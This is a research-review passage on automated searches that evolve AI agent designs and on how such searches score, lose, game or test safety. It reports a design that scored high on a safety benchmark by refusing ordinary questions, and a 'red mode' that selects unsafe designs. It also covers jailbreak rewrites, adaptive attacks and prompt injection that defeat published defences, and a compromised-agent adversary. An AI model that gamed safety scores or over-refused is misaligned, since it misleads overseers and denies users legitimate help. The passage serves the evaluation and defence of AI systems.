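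An agent architecture can lose safety features through drift, even when losing them doesn't improve its score. A safety feature that has no effect on the score survives only as long as no edit happens to break it. If each edit has a 5% chance of breaking the feature, it has only a 36% chance of still working after 20 edits. Edits can also improve safety by accident.

The choice among existing designs can be just as arbitrary. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) describes a search with a capability-only mode, which scores designs on a single benchmark and omits the prompts for safer designs. Of the search's seven hand-written starting designs, the best at reading comprehension scored 25.8% on a safety benchmark, while the safest scored 40.8% and came third at reading comprehension. A search that selected only on reading comprehension would pass over the safest design without any sign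 that it had done so.

Drift can also add new flaws. Shao and colleagues used 25 pairs of tasks to test agents that write and reuse their own tools. In one pair, the agent first unpacks an ordinary archive file, then a similar archive that may contain a file path crafted to reach the computer's password file. A tool can handle the first archive perfectly and still be unsafe on the second. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks, either because the tool was insecure or because they used it carelessly. These agents did not come from a search, but a search that scored only the first task would not penalize a tool for being insecure.

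Yu and colleagues' functionality-only results fit drift best, because the changes are small and go in both directions. The results are also consistent with no effect, or with a modest loss of security that is too small to detect with 116 held-out tasks.

The AFlow result is much clearer, but it comes from one base model and one final workflow. Another search might settle on a workflow without an ensemble step, or use a base model that refuses more consistently. Shao and colleagues measured safety only at the start and the end, so their results don't show whether refusals fell suddenly when the ensemble step appeared or gradually as the prompts changed. Their experiment shows that a search on harmless programming exercises can remove most of an agent's refusals, but not how often that happens.

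Repeating the search several times with different base models would give a first estimate. Some of those searches should start from a design with a working safety check, so that the meta agent has a chance to delete it. Testing every candidate on the same harmful requests, without showing the results to the meta agent, would also reveal which edits caused the losses. For 20 candidates, the 160 requests in RedCode-Gen would add 3,200 runs to a search, about a third as many as Hu and colleagues used for their ARC experiment.

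## Scoring safety alongside task performance

If a search loses safe behaviour because nothing scored it, the obvious remedy is to score it. Every design then has two scores, and the search needs a rule for choosing between a design that performs better and one that is safer. One such rule is to add harmful requests to the search set, as in the earlier worked example, and average over all the tasks. If harmful requests make up a share $q$ of the tasks, this average gives safety a weight of $q$ and task performance a weight of $1-q$.

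### Four ways to combine two scores

Let $P(H)$ be the performance score of a design $H$ and $S(H)$ its safety score, both out of 100. A weighted sum picks the design with the highest value of

$$w\,P(H) + (1-w)\,S(H)$$

where $w$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on performance. A hard threshold instead sets a minimum safety score and picks the best performer that reaches it:

$$\max_H P(H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(H) \ge s_{\min}$$

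Pareto selection keeps the whole Pareto front instead of a single design. It discards a design $H$ only if some other design $H'$ has $P(H') \ge P(H)$ and $S(H') \ge S(H)$, with at least one inequality strict.

Tchebycheff scoring, named after a Russian mathematician, measures how far each design falls short of an ideal point $(P^*, S^*)$. This point combines the best performance and the best safety that the search has seen so far, usually in two different designs. The rule picks the design with the lowest value of

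$$\max\{\, w\,(P^* - P(H)),\; (1-w)\,(S^* - S(H)) \,\}$$

Only the larger of the two weighted shortfalls counts, so a design can't make up for poor safety by performing even better.

The rules can disagree about the same designs. Suppose a search has found these three:

| Design | Performance | Safety | Weighted sum, $w = 0.5$ | Tchebycheff score, $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 25 |
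| B | 62 | 62 | 62 | 14 |
| C | 40 | 90 | 65 | 25 |

B never has the highest weighted sum. For any weight $w$, A scores $40 + 50w$ and C scores $90 - 50w$. Both score 65 when $w$ is 0.5, and at every other weight one of them scores above 65, while B always scores 62. On a graph of the two scores, B lies below the straight line between A and C, and a design below that line can't have the highest weighted sum. Mathematicians call a front with this shape non-convex.

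With equal weights and an ideal point of (90, 90), Tchebycheff scoring picks B, as it would for any $w$ between about 0.36 and 0.64. A threshold picks A if the minimum safety score is 40, B if it is 60, and C if it is 65. Pareto selection keeps all three, so someone still has to choose between them later.

If a team would always trade one point of safety for one point of performance, A and C are better than B, and the weighted sum ranks them correctly. Tchebycheff scoring suits a team that thinks no amount of performance makes up for a safety score of 40.

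### How AgentBreeder searches

AgentBreeder uses Pareto selection. Besides the capability-only mode described earlier, it has a "blue" mode, which looks for designs that are both capable and safe, and a "red" mode, which looks for capable but unsafe ones. Rosser and Foerster start each search from the same seven seed designs. Each generation then has five steps:

1. The evaluator scores every new design on one capability benchmark and one safety benchmark.
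2. An embedding model converts the design's name and code into a list of 12 numbers. Similar text gives similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm uses these numbers to sort the whole population into groups of similar designs. The number of groups can change from one generation to the next.
4. The search finds the Pareto front within each group. The designs on these fronts are the elites.
5. The meta agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes ten new designs based on randomly chosen elites. In a mutation it changes one elite according to a short written instruction, and in a crossover it combines two. Mutations are twice as likely.

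The groups protect unusual designs because a new kind of agent competes only with designs that resemble it, so it can survive while it is still weak. This assumes that similar code behaves similarly, which may not be true of agents. Yu and colleagues compared 465 pairs of evolved designs and found almost no correlation (0.03) between differences in code and differences in score. They used a different measure of code difference from AgentBreeder's, but their result suggests that the groups may preserve variety in wording more than variety in behaviour.

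The safety benchmark, SaladData, contains harmful questions rewritten with jailbreak techniques, which are ways of phrasing a request to get around a model's refusals. Each design answers 100 of these rewritten questions during the search. A language model judges each answer against yes-or-no questions that Rosser and Foerster adapted from Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models.

Blue mode also adds seven safety instructions to the meta agent's 18 mutation instructions for raising capability, so about 28% of mutations should aim at safety if every instruction is equally likely to be chosen. One safety instruction is to add an agent responsible for ethical oversight, and another is to add a mechanism that returns a default output when it detects harmful patterns. Because blue mode changes both the scoring and the instructions, its results can't be used to separate the effects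 of the two.

### Where the 79.4% gain comes from

Rosser and Foerster report that blue mode raised safety by an average of 79.4% while capability stayed the same or improved. They ran it for 20 generations on each of three capability benchmarks: DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science). After excluding designs that had gamed the safety score, they chose the design with the highest sum of capability and safety from each run. The table shows the results on 250 held-out samples per benchmark.

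| Search run on | Capability of best seed | Capability of chosen design | Safety of chosen design | Helpfulness of chosen design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | 32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

The safest seed scored 40.8 on safety. The three chosen designs average 73.2, or 79.4% higher. The individual runs gained 111%, 107% and 21%, so two of them account for nearly all of the average gain. The smallest gain, in the GPQA run, was 8.4 points, with a margin of error of about 8.8 points.

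The two large gains came with lower capability or helpfulness. The DROP design scored 16 points below the best seed at reading comprehension, and worse than six of the seven seeds. This contradicts the claim that capability stayed the same or improved. The MMLU design kept its capability but scored 76.0 on helpfulness, compared with 85.2 to 87.2 for the seeds. None of the three runs produced a design that was clearly safer than the seeds and also matched the best of them on capability and helpfulness.

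Rosser and Foerster cite a 21.0% gain on GPQA as an example of improved capability. That gain came from a different design, which scored 39.2 on GPQA but only 57.6 on helpfulness.

The size of the gain also depends on the choice of baseline, because the seeds' safety scores varied widely between experiments. A seed that assigns expert roles to the model scored 18.0 on safety in the blue-mode experiment. In the red-mode experiment, which used the same benchmark with the scoring reversed, its result corresponds to a safety score of 53.6. The average gain would be 37% if measured against 53.6 instead of 40.8.

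A better comparison is with the capability-only mode, whose selected designs scored 39.4, 58.0 and 43.8 on the safety benchmark, about 47, 26 and 5 points below the blue-mode designs. This is reasonable evidence that blue mode can make designs safer, though one run per benchmark is little evidence of how reliably it does so. Rosser and Foerster also tested three designs from Hu and colleagues' original search, which didn't score designs for safety. These averaged 64.8, so a design can do fairly well on this benchmark without being selected for safety.

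The two objectives conflicted in the DROP run. Its most capable design scored 79.0 on reading comprehension and 46.4 on safety, while the chosen design scored 62.0 and 86.0, giving up 17 points of capability for 39.6 points of safety. A weighted sum would rank the more capable design higher only if it weighted capability more than 2.3 times as heavily as safety. Pareto selection kept both kinds of design available, but the final choice still depended on weights, since it went to the design with the highest sum, which weights the two scores equally.

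### A safe score from refusing too much

One design from the GPQA run scored 95.2% on the safety benchmark, more than twice the safest seed's score. It also scored 31.2% on GPQA, normal for this set of designs. Neither of the two scores that guided the search indicated a problem.

Rosser and Foerster found the problem by testing helpfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of ordinary questions about subjects such as health and law, which people often answer wrongly. The design scored 49.6%, about 43% below the most helpful seed. They explain that a design can game the safety score by giving a trivial answer, such as an apology and a refusal to help, to any question outside its subject.

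The capability benchmark, GPQA, couldn't catch a design that refuses every question requiring a written answer. GPQA is multiple choice, the safety prompts ask for written answers, and AgentBreeder tells each design which format to use. A design could therefore answer only when the format is a single letter, losing nothing on GPQA and getting a nearly perfect safety score. TruthfulQA exposes such a design because its questions are harmless and, in this test, open-ended.

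None of the four combining rules solves this problem. A design that refuses every safety prompt scores 100 on safety, so it stays on the Pareto front, and the search keeps using it as a parent, unless another design also scores 100 and performs better on the task. It also passes a safety threshold. With a simple sum, the design that scored 95.2 on safety would have beaten the chosen GPQA design by 126.4 to 86.0, so Rosser and Foerster had to exclude it separately.

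Under Tchebycheff scoring, a design that refuses everything can change which other design wins. If the ideal point is 90 for task performance and 90 for safety, and two designs that attempt the tasks score (80, 70) and (65, 80), their largest shortfalls are 20 and 25, so with equal weights the first design wins. If the refusing design then raises the best safety score to 100, the largest shortfalls become 30 and 25, and the second design wins. The search then favours the safer design because the ideal point includes a safety score that no useful agent could reach.

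AgentBreeder used the helpfulness test only to check finished designs. The search didn't reward designs for passing the test, so it could spend many generations improving designs that would later fail.

### Rewarding the right refusals

A search can include helpfulness in the safety score by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) builds its reward this way from U-SafeBench, a benchmark in which the safety of a request depends on who makes it. For example, an agent asked to buy a bottle of tequila should refuse if the user has said they have hepatitis, but it should help an ordinary member of the public with the same kind of request.

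If $r_u$ is the share of unsafe requests that a design refuses and $c_b$ is the share of matched benign requests that it carries out, the reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,r_u + \tfrac{1}{2}\,c_b$$

A language model classifies each answer as a refusal, compliance or a partial response, which gets half credit. A design that ignores the user's profile and refuses the same share $r$ of both groups scores $\tfrac{1}{2}r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r) = 0.5$, even if it refuses everything or complies with everything. To score higher, a design has to tell the two groups apart.

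MoMHa extends Lee and colleagues' Meta-Harness to three objectives and ranks candidates by a weighted sum:

$$R = \text{accuracy} + \text{safety} - \lambda\,\text{tokens}$$

In the combined score $R$, one point of safety counts as much as one point of accuracy, and $\lambda$ is set so that using 1,000 fewer tokens also counts as much as one point of accuracy. The meta agent sees the accuracy, safety and token scores separately, so it can tell which of them an edit has changed. A candidate replaces the current best only if its $R$ is strictly higher.

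Mukherjee and Tanjim ran a separate search for each of ten task types. Seven tested capabilities such as mathematics, coding and database queries, and three used the paired safety reward for illegal activity, physical health and mental health. Each type had 50 examples for the search and 50 for the test. The searches used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the base model, and the resulting designs then ran on 12 models.

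The MoMHa designs averaged 78.1% on the three safety types, compared with 56.9% for the Meta-Harness baseline. They scored 65.5% on illegal activity (baseline 44.4%), 75.5% on physical health (baseline 70.6%) and 93.8% on mental health (baseline 56.6%). On illegal activity, the baseline did worse than a design that refuses everything.

The 21-point difference shows that MoMHa's search improved on a basic design, not what happens when a search ignores safety. For the three safety types, the Meta-Harness figures come from a prepared baseline design, because Mukherjee and Tanjim didn't run the Meta-Harness search on them. TextGrad, which rewrites prompts using written feedback but leaves the rest of the code unchanged, is a harder comparison. It scored 0.747, 3.4 points below MoMHa.

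The safety designs put the user's profile before the request and included an instruction for the model to check first whether that profile makes the request illegal or unethical. Part of this strategy came from people, who gave the meta agent written guidance with suggested strategies for each task type. Mukherjee and Tanjim say that the meta agent selected, combined and refined these strategies instead of inventing its own. The prompt for one design also mentions prosecutors who may not take part in politics. This detail may reflect the examples in the search set, although the design was also tested on unseen examples.

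Removing separate safety guidance from the search lowered the safety score from 0.781 to 0.716. Mukherjee and Tanjim attribute the drop to the missing guidance. But they describe the guidance as a list of permitted software packages and rules for output formats, and it isn't obvious why those would help an agent decide whom to refuse. With 50 test examples per type, some of the difference could be due to chance.

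MoMHa also doesn't show that one design can both do mathematics well and refuse the right requests, because separate searches produced the designs for those two jobs. For the capability tasks, the only safety score Mukherjee and Tanjim report is a check of the code for banned operations, which every MoMHa design passes. If that check is the safety term in $R$ for those tasks, it adds the same amount to every candidate's score and can't affect the ranking.

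Their main results use another combined score, which multiplies a design's accuracy by the method's average safety score and divides by the logarithm of the tokens used. A mathematics design therefore gets credit for refusals made by a different design. On multiple-choice questions, MoMHa was less accurate than the baseline (57.8% to 69.8%) and used more than twice as many tokens, yet its combined score was slightly higher (0.408 to 0.407). Mukherjee and Tanjim acknowledge that this score favours methods with high safety on every task, and they publish the separate figures. A search team should also publish separate figures, because a combined score can hide a 12-point loss in accuracy.

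### Harmony Harness and the choice of rule

Yu and colleagues' Harmony Harness uses Tchebycheff scoring to search for designs that write working and secure code. It keeps several current designs, one for each weighting of the two objectives. One run used five weightings, ranging from security alone to working code alone.

In each round, the meta agent takes the design for one weighting and studies its failures on the objective which that weighting favours. Its diagnosis must quote the design's run logs, and the program checks that the quotation appears in them. If the check still fails after a retry, the search ignores the diagnosis. The meta agent then edits the design, and the evaluator scores the new version on both objectives.

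The new design replaces the current one for that weighting if its largest weighted shortfall is smaller. It can also replace the design for a neighbouring weighting, up to two replacements in all. A design that does well on security can therefore survive without beating the best design for functionality. At the end, Yu and colleagues choose the design whose lower score is highest, so a design that scores 70 on both beats one that scores 90 and 60.

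Yu and colleagues compared this rule with others by running several searches on the 30 SecRepoBench search tasks. They report percentages averaged over three runs, which the table converts to numbers of tasks.

| Rule for accepting a new design | Working | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 20 | 17 | 14 (46.7%) |
| Working code only | 22 | 18 | 17 (56.7%) |
| Security only | 21 | 20 | 14 (46.7%) |
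| Weighted sum | 21 | 22 | 21 (70.0%) |
| Hard threshold | 21 | 18 | 18 (60.0%) |
| One objective per generation, in turn | 21 | 23 | 21 (70.0%) |
| Two designs, evolved separately and combined | 18 | 18 | 16 (53.3%) |
| Full Harmony Harness | 23 | 28 | 23 (76.7%) |

The last column is the most useful because it treats a program as a failure if it is insecure or doesn't work. This prevents a program from scoring well by rejecting nearly all input, which may block an attack but, like excessive refusal, doesn't do the job. The security-only search made three more solutions secure, but the number that were both working and secure didn't change.

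The separate scores limit what the combined one can be. If $F$ is the share of working solutions and $S$ is the share of secure ones, the share $B$ that are both must satisfy

$$\max(0,\, F + S - 1) \;\le\; B \;\le\; \min(F, S)$$

With the weighted sum, $B$ equals $F$, so every working solution was already secure, and more security alone could not have raised the combined score. The full method produced six more secure solutions than the weighted sum, but only two more that were both working and secure. Yu and colleagues emphasise the full method's 20-point lead in security, but much of that lead on these tasks comes from code that didn't work.

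A two-task difference is also small. Yu and colleagues report that the starting design scored 66.7% for working code in this comparison and 56.7% in another experiment on the same search set, a gap of three tasks. The nine-task advantage over doing no search is much harder to attribute to noise.

Besides Tchebycheff scoring, the full method divides edits into general improvements and benchmark-specific ones, and it uses a planner to assemble a workflow for each task. Tchebycheff scoring alone reached 63.3%, adding the divided edits raised that to 66.7%, and adding the planner raised it to 76.7%. Yu and colleagues say that the alternative rules in the table also had both features, so the fair comparison is between the full method's 76.7% and the weighted sum's 70.0%. But elsewhere in the paper they compare the weighted sum's 70.0% with the 63.3% from Tchebycheff scoring alone, and conclude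 that the scoring rule by itself doesn't explain their lead.

### Why the threshold stalled

The threshold search increased the number of secure solutions by only one over the starting design. Yu and colleagues explain that a threshold rejects every design below the minimum security level but gives no credit for security above it. Under Tchebycheff scoring, security continues to affect which design is chosen as long as its weighted shortfall is larger than that of task performance.

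The result fits this explanation, but it also depends on how high the minimum is. The search stops improving security early if the minimum is low, while a high minimum may rule out every design the search can currently produce, leaving it none to improve. A team could raise the minimum gradually as the designs improve, though Yu and colleagues don't include this in their comparison.

Random variation makes thresholds less strict than they look. Suppose a team requires designs to succeed on at least 60% of 30 security tasks. A design with a true success rate of 55% has more than a one-in-three chance of meeting that threshold. If a search produces 20 such designs, at least one will almost certainly pass. The team should therefore set the threshold above the level it needs, or test the winning design again on new tasks.

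A threshold is still the clearest rule when an agent must reach a certain level of safety to be used at all. A company that won't release an agent that deletes customer records doesn't want a search to accept deletions in exchange for faster answers. The problem in this experiment came from using the threshold as the only incentive to improve security. A search could set a minimum and also reward agents for exceeding it.

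### When the two objectives don't conflict

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, functionality and security often improved together. They ran one search with Tchebycheff scoring alone to see what trade-offs it would find. After two generations, the front contained two designs. One scored 70.0 for working code and 70.0 for secure code, and the other scored 56.7 and 76.7. In the third generation, a single design scored 70.0 and 76.7, matching or beating both earlier designs on each measure.

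When one design is best on both objectives, every rule in this comparison picks it. It has the highest weighted sum for any weights, its Tchebycheff shortfall is zero, and it is the only design on the Pareto front. If any design passes a safety threshold, this one does, and no other has a higher performance score. The problem in the example with designs A, B and C, where no weighted sum could select the middle design, does not arise.

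On BaxBench, the final front had two designs, at (75.0, 60.7) and (71.4, 64.3). Across the 28 tasks, the first produced one more working solution and the second produced one more secure solution, which isn't enough to show a lasting trade-off.

A search that scored only security raised the number of secure solutions on the BaxBench search set from 14 to 19 but lowered the number of working ones from 17 to 14. Security and functionality can therefore conflict in secure coding, but a search that scores both can mostly avoid this.

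Yu and colleagues argue that their method's benefit on these benchmarks is its constant pressure on whichever objective lags behind. They suggest testing it next where the objectives conflict more, for example on security fixes that break old tests, or on tasks that include hostile text meant to take over the agent. AgentBreeder's DROP run, where the most capable design and the safest one were far apart on both scores, is closer to that kind of problem.

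### Secure code and an agent's own conduct

Secure code is a convenient test of whether a search can optimize for two objectives. Yu and colleagues chose it because the score comes from running the finished program, not from a language model's rating of an answer. Their results are good evidence that a search can improve a second measurable quality of an agent's work without giving up the first.

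An agent that writes secure code isn't necessarily safe. The security score describes the program the agent delivers, and a ransomware program can be free of memory errors. If a search makes an agent better at finding and fixing security flaws, the agent may also become more useful to people with bad intentions. An agent could even read private files or delete a backup while writing a secure program, and the security test would not record it.

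AgentBreeder and MoMHa come closer to measuring the agent's own behaviour, because they test whether it helps with harmful requests. But both use a language model to judge the agent's written replies, and neither safety score measures what an agent does with real tools over many steps. An agent might decline a harmful request in conversation and still take a dangerous shortcut during an ordinary task.

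To select for safe conduct, a search needs tasks in which the agent can do damage and the evaluator independently checks for damage. A bug-fixing task could include a backup folder that the agent has no reason to touch, and the evaluator could compare the folder before and after the run. The agent from the earlier example, which fixes the bug but deletes the backups, would then fail the task. As with refusals, some matched tasks should require the agent to delete files, so that a design can't get a perfect score by never deleting anything.

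## Using search to find unsafe designs and attacks

AgentBreeder, MoMHa and Harmony Harness all measure safety with tests written before the search began. A search can raise a design's safety score by fitting the design to those particular tests, just as it can fit a design to the quirks of one set of mathematics problems.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Suppose a safety benchmark contains harmful requests that use five kinds of disguise. A meta agent could add a filter that recognises these disguises and refuses anything that uses them. The design would then score 100% on both the search set and held-out requests from the same benchmark, because both use the same disguises. The design's only protection against a sixth kind of disguise would be the base model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

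An adaptive attacker sees which attempts fail and changes the next one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences only add to or rearrange the prompt's text, which is among the easiest changes for a meta agent to make. As few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against these two, but over 95% of adaptive attacks did.

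The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks can be smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) covers defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. With one small model, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. With another model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

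People designed those defences, whereas *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used search to fit programs to particular opponents. In this harmless experiment, a language model evolved programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. The experiment ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written opponents. Between them, the evolved programs beat or tied 96.3% of those opponents, but a single evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% on average.

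They then ran searches in rounds, where each new program had to beat the winners of earlier rounds. Later programs did better against human-written opponents that the search had never used. Keeping up to ten past winners as opponents, instead of only the latest, cut the number of rock-paper-scissors loops (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) by 77%. The result may not carry over fully to agents, because Core War programs only have to win, whereas an agent also has to stay useful. But it suggests that a search needs changing opponents to produce designs that can cope with new ones.

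A search can look for weaknesses by varying either the design or the attack. AgentBreeder's red mode keeps the harmful prompts fixed and looks for designs that handle them badly, while a system called MaMa looks for new attacks on each design.

### AgentBreeder's red mode

Red mode uses the Pareto selection described earlier but reverses the safety score, so a design earns points for answers that the judge rates unsafe. Rosser and Foerster give the meta agent only the mutation instructions for raising capability and don't tell it to look for harm, so it is selection that favours unsafe designs. They intend this to model a team that unknowingly rewards unsafe behaviour while trying to build a better agent.

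Red mode ran for 10 generations and used DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, as the capability score. In this table, harm is the percentage of jailbreak prompts that got an unsafe answer.

| Design | Reading comprehension | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Seven seed designs, range | 62.6 to 74.9 | 46.4 to 76.8 |
| Most harmful seed | 68.2 | 76.8 |
| Most harmful evolved design | 67.7 | 81.6 |
| Most capable evolved design | 75.0 | 26.0 |

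The most harmful evolved design and the most harmful seed, which is simple step-by-step reasoning, are both about as good at reading comprehension as an ordinary seed. A team that looked only at that score would have no reason to suspect either one.

### Whether unsafe designs are easier to find

Rosser and Foerster conclude that unsafe designs are easier to find than safe ones, because red mode beat every seed on harm with half as many generations as blue mode. They add that a design may be more likely to weaken a base model's resistance to attack than to strengthen it.

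Their results don't establish either claim. The worst evolved design scored 4.8 points higher on harm than the worst seed, and each score has a margin of error of 4.8 points. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is

$$\sqrt{4.8^2 + 4.8^2} \approx 6.8$$

The evolved design could therefore be anywhere from 2 points less harmful to nearly 12 points more harmful. The seeds' scores also changed by more than this between experiments. In the blue-mode experiment, the expert-role seed did slightly worse than the worst design that red mode found.

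Blue mode also moved its score much further than red mode did. Its DROP run covered about three-quarters of the distance from the safest seed to a perfect score, while red mode covered about a fifth of the distance from the worst seed to 100% harm. Blue mode had an advantage, with twice as many generations and extra instructions aimed at safety, but these results still give no evidence that harm was the easier target.

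The most capable evolved design fits the claim least. It gave unsafe answers to 26.0% of the prompts, 20 percentage points below the safest seed's rate, and its reading score matched the best seed's. So a search that rewarded harm also produced a design safer than any it started with. Pareto selection would have kept this design for its capability, however little harm it did. Rosser and Foerster don't report helpfulness for red mode, so the design may have become safer by refusing too much, like the blue-mode design that gamed its safety score.

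They also found that searches that selected only for capability did not strongly push designs towards safe or unsafe behaviour. Their claim could be tested more directly by generating many designs without selecting any, then counting how many were less safe than the design each was based on.

Red mode can still serve as a stress test before release, as Rosser and Foerster suggest. It shows how badly a base model can behave inside designs that look ordinary, but only on attacks already in the benchmark. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) instead used a version of Meta Agent Search to design the attacking systems. Its attack success rate against one open model was 96%, up from 60% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

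### The game in MaMa

*MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) lets the attacks change along with the design. It covers systems of cooperating agents in which an adversary has taken over one agent. The adversary chooses the agent and rewrites its instructions, but can't change the tools or which agents may communicate. Nöther and colleagues argue that a system that stays safe against this adversary should also cope with weaker attackers and accidental failures.

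They model the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other responds after seeing it. The designer moves first. In a lighter notation, it looks for

$$\max_{H}\left[\,Q(H) + \eta \min_{a \in A(H)} S(H,a)\right]$$

$Q(H)$ is the average quality of the design's work when it is not under attack. $A(H)$ is the set of attacks that rewrite no more than the permitted number of agents, and $S(H,a)$ is the average safety under attack $a$. The weight $\eta$ is 1 in the main experiments. The designer optimises for both quality and safety, while the adversary tries only to minimise safety.

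Because the adversary moves second, the worst attack determines the safety score. For example, two designs might do equally good work, but under three possible attacks the first scores 5, 5 and 1 for safety, and the second scores 3 every time. The second design wins this game because an adversary would always choose the third attack against the first design. The first design has the higher average, though, and a fixed test with only the first two attacks would rate it as perfect.

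### How the search runs

Nobody can check every possible attack, so MaMa uses a language model to search for strong ones. The search for designs starts from a simple hand-written system with two common guards, one that limits each agent to the tools it needs and one that filters tools. In each of 25 generations, the meta agent picks an earlier design using AFlow's selection formula. It reads descriptions of the five strongest attacks against that design and feedback on the quality of its work, then makes one change, such as adding an agent or rewriting an agent's instructions.

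The evaluator runs the new design 10 times without an attack. The adversary then makes 25 attempts. Before each new attempt, it receives its five most successful attacks so far. The search then adds the design to the archive, along with its scores and the strongest attacks. At the end, the search returns the design with the highest sum of quality and safety under attack.

This adds up to 875 runs per search, of which 625 are attacks. The searches took between two and almost five days for each type of task. GPT-5.1 was the meta agent, and Llama 3.3 70B ran the agents inside the designs. Nöther and colleagues used Qwen3 32B as the adversary because other models tended to refuse the role.

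Language-model judges rated quality and safety from 1 to 5, where 5 is best. The table shows the safety scores on four types of task. The attacked columns average the five strongest of 25 attacks, and the unattacked column averages the five least safe of 25 normal runs.

| Task | Starting system, no attack | Starting system, attacked | MaMa design, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
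| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Writing code | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

In travel planning, a score of 4 means a harmless annoyance, 3 includes minor harm such as a spam message, and 1 means possible real-world harm. The MaMa designs recovered most of the safety that the attack had removed, and nearly all of it for articles and code.

Many of these designs require one agent to request an important action, another to draft it, and a third to approve it, so taking over one agent isn't enough to carry it out. Some also include instructions for agents to watch each other and repair any damage, for example by sending an apology if another agent sends spam. An apology may reduce the harm, but the spam has still gone out, and a judge that sees both messages might rate the outcome better than it deserves.

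### Comparison with other methods

Nöther and colleagues also ran the search without the adversary, scoring designs only on quality, which makes it close to AFlow. They report that MaMa's designs were much safer than those from the quality-only search in all six environments they tested, with little or no loss of quality. In some environments, MaMa's designs also had higher quality.

The quality-only search has neither an adversary nor a safety score, so this comparison shows that MaMa's whole procedure makes designs safer, but not whether adaptive attacks matter. Testing that would require a third search that scored safety against a fixed set of attacks. If its designs were just as safe as MaMa's under a new adversary, most of the benefit would come from scoring safety rather than from adapting the attacks.

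In a comparison with existing guards, Nöther and colleagues gave the adversary a specific harmful action to bring about and used fixed rules to check whether it happened. Guardian Agents, an earlier method from the same group, uses separate agents to intercept messages and tool calls and stops the run when it detects something malicious.

| Attack success rate | Starting guards | Guardian Agents | MaMa |
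|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 56.5% | 52.4% | 17.0% |
| Personal assistant | 39.5% | 30.6% | 15.0% |
| Financial articles | 9.0% | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| Writing code | 46.7% | 44.8% | 24.8% |

These are the most convincing results in the paper, because the attack differs from the one used in the search and the score doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. MaMa clearly leads on three of the four tasks and roughly ties with Guardian Agents on financial articles. Still, almost a quarter of the attacks on the code-writing system succeeded.

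### Attackers that the search had not used

MaMa's designs also resisted prompt injection through tool outputs fairly well. In travel planning, the attack success rate was 0.7%, compared with 10.2% for Guardian Agents. For the personal assistant, it was 24.5%, compared with 29.9%. In code writing, MaMa's 9.7% was no better than the 7.9% for a simple rule that agents should treat marked text as data. None of the injections worked on the article writers, with or without MaMa, because those agents call their tools only at the end of a run.

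When Gemma 3 27B replaced Qwen3 32B as the adversary, the code-writing design's safety score fell from 4.63 to 4.00, while the other three scores stayed the same or rose. Nöther and colleagues also tried three other models for the agents. Across all combinations of task, agent model and adversary, safety under attack stayed between 3.73 and 4.93. They don't give matching scores for the starting systems with those models, so some of the safety may come from the models themselves.

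Most designs stayed safe with up to three compromised agents, although the search had assumed only one. Safety often fell steeply beyond that, when the adversary controlled more than half of the agents. When the search assumed three compromised agents instead, every system lost some quality, with the personal assistant dropping from 3.4 to 1.5. Safety rose slightly for two of the four tasks and fell for the other two. Nöther and colleagues don't make clear whether they tested each design against the number of attackers it was built for. If they did, a stable safety score would still be an improvement, because it was achieved against more attackers.

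### A weak adversary makes a design look safe

All of MaMa's safety scores depend on how strong the adversary is. When Nöther and colleagues compared six models as adversaries in travel planning, the average safety score under the five strongest attacks ranged from 2.2 with Gemma 3 27B to 4.84 with Mistral 7B. A team that used only Mistral 7B would have seen almost no danger. A more capable model isn't necessarily a stronger adversary, since the average was 3.9 with GPT-5-mini, slightly higher than the score of MaMa's finished travel design against Qwen3 32B.

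Selection makes this problem worse. Suppose 25 designs share a flaw, and each of the adversary's attempts has a one-in-20 chance of finding it. If the attempts are independent, 25 attempts on a design will miss the flaw about 28% of the time. About seven of the designs would then look safe, and the search would choose one of them. Repeating the attacks on the chosen design helps, and Nöther and colleagues report averages over three evaluations. They also found that more than 25 attempts rarely produced stronger attacks, but this shows only the limit of the adversary they used, and a person or a newer model might find attacks that it missed.

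MaMa also starts the adversary from scratch for each new design. An edit that blocks one attack could bring back a weakness that an earlier edit had fixed, and the adversary would have to find it again. Rerunning old attacks would guard against this, much as keeping past opponents reduced the loops in Core War. Some old attacks would need adapting first, because they target particular agents that a later design may have renamed or removed.

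### Errors in the judges

Both AgentBreeder's harm scores and MaMa's main safety scores come from language models. On 50 randomly chosen runs, the ratings from MaMa's safety judge agreed closely with human ratings, with a weighted kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce). But a search favours designs that the judge rates highly, including any it rates too highly, so the selected designs are not a random sample.

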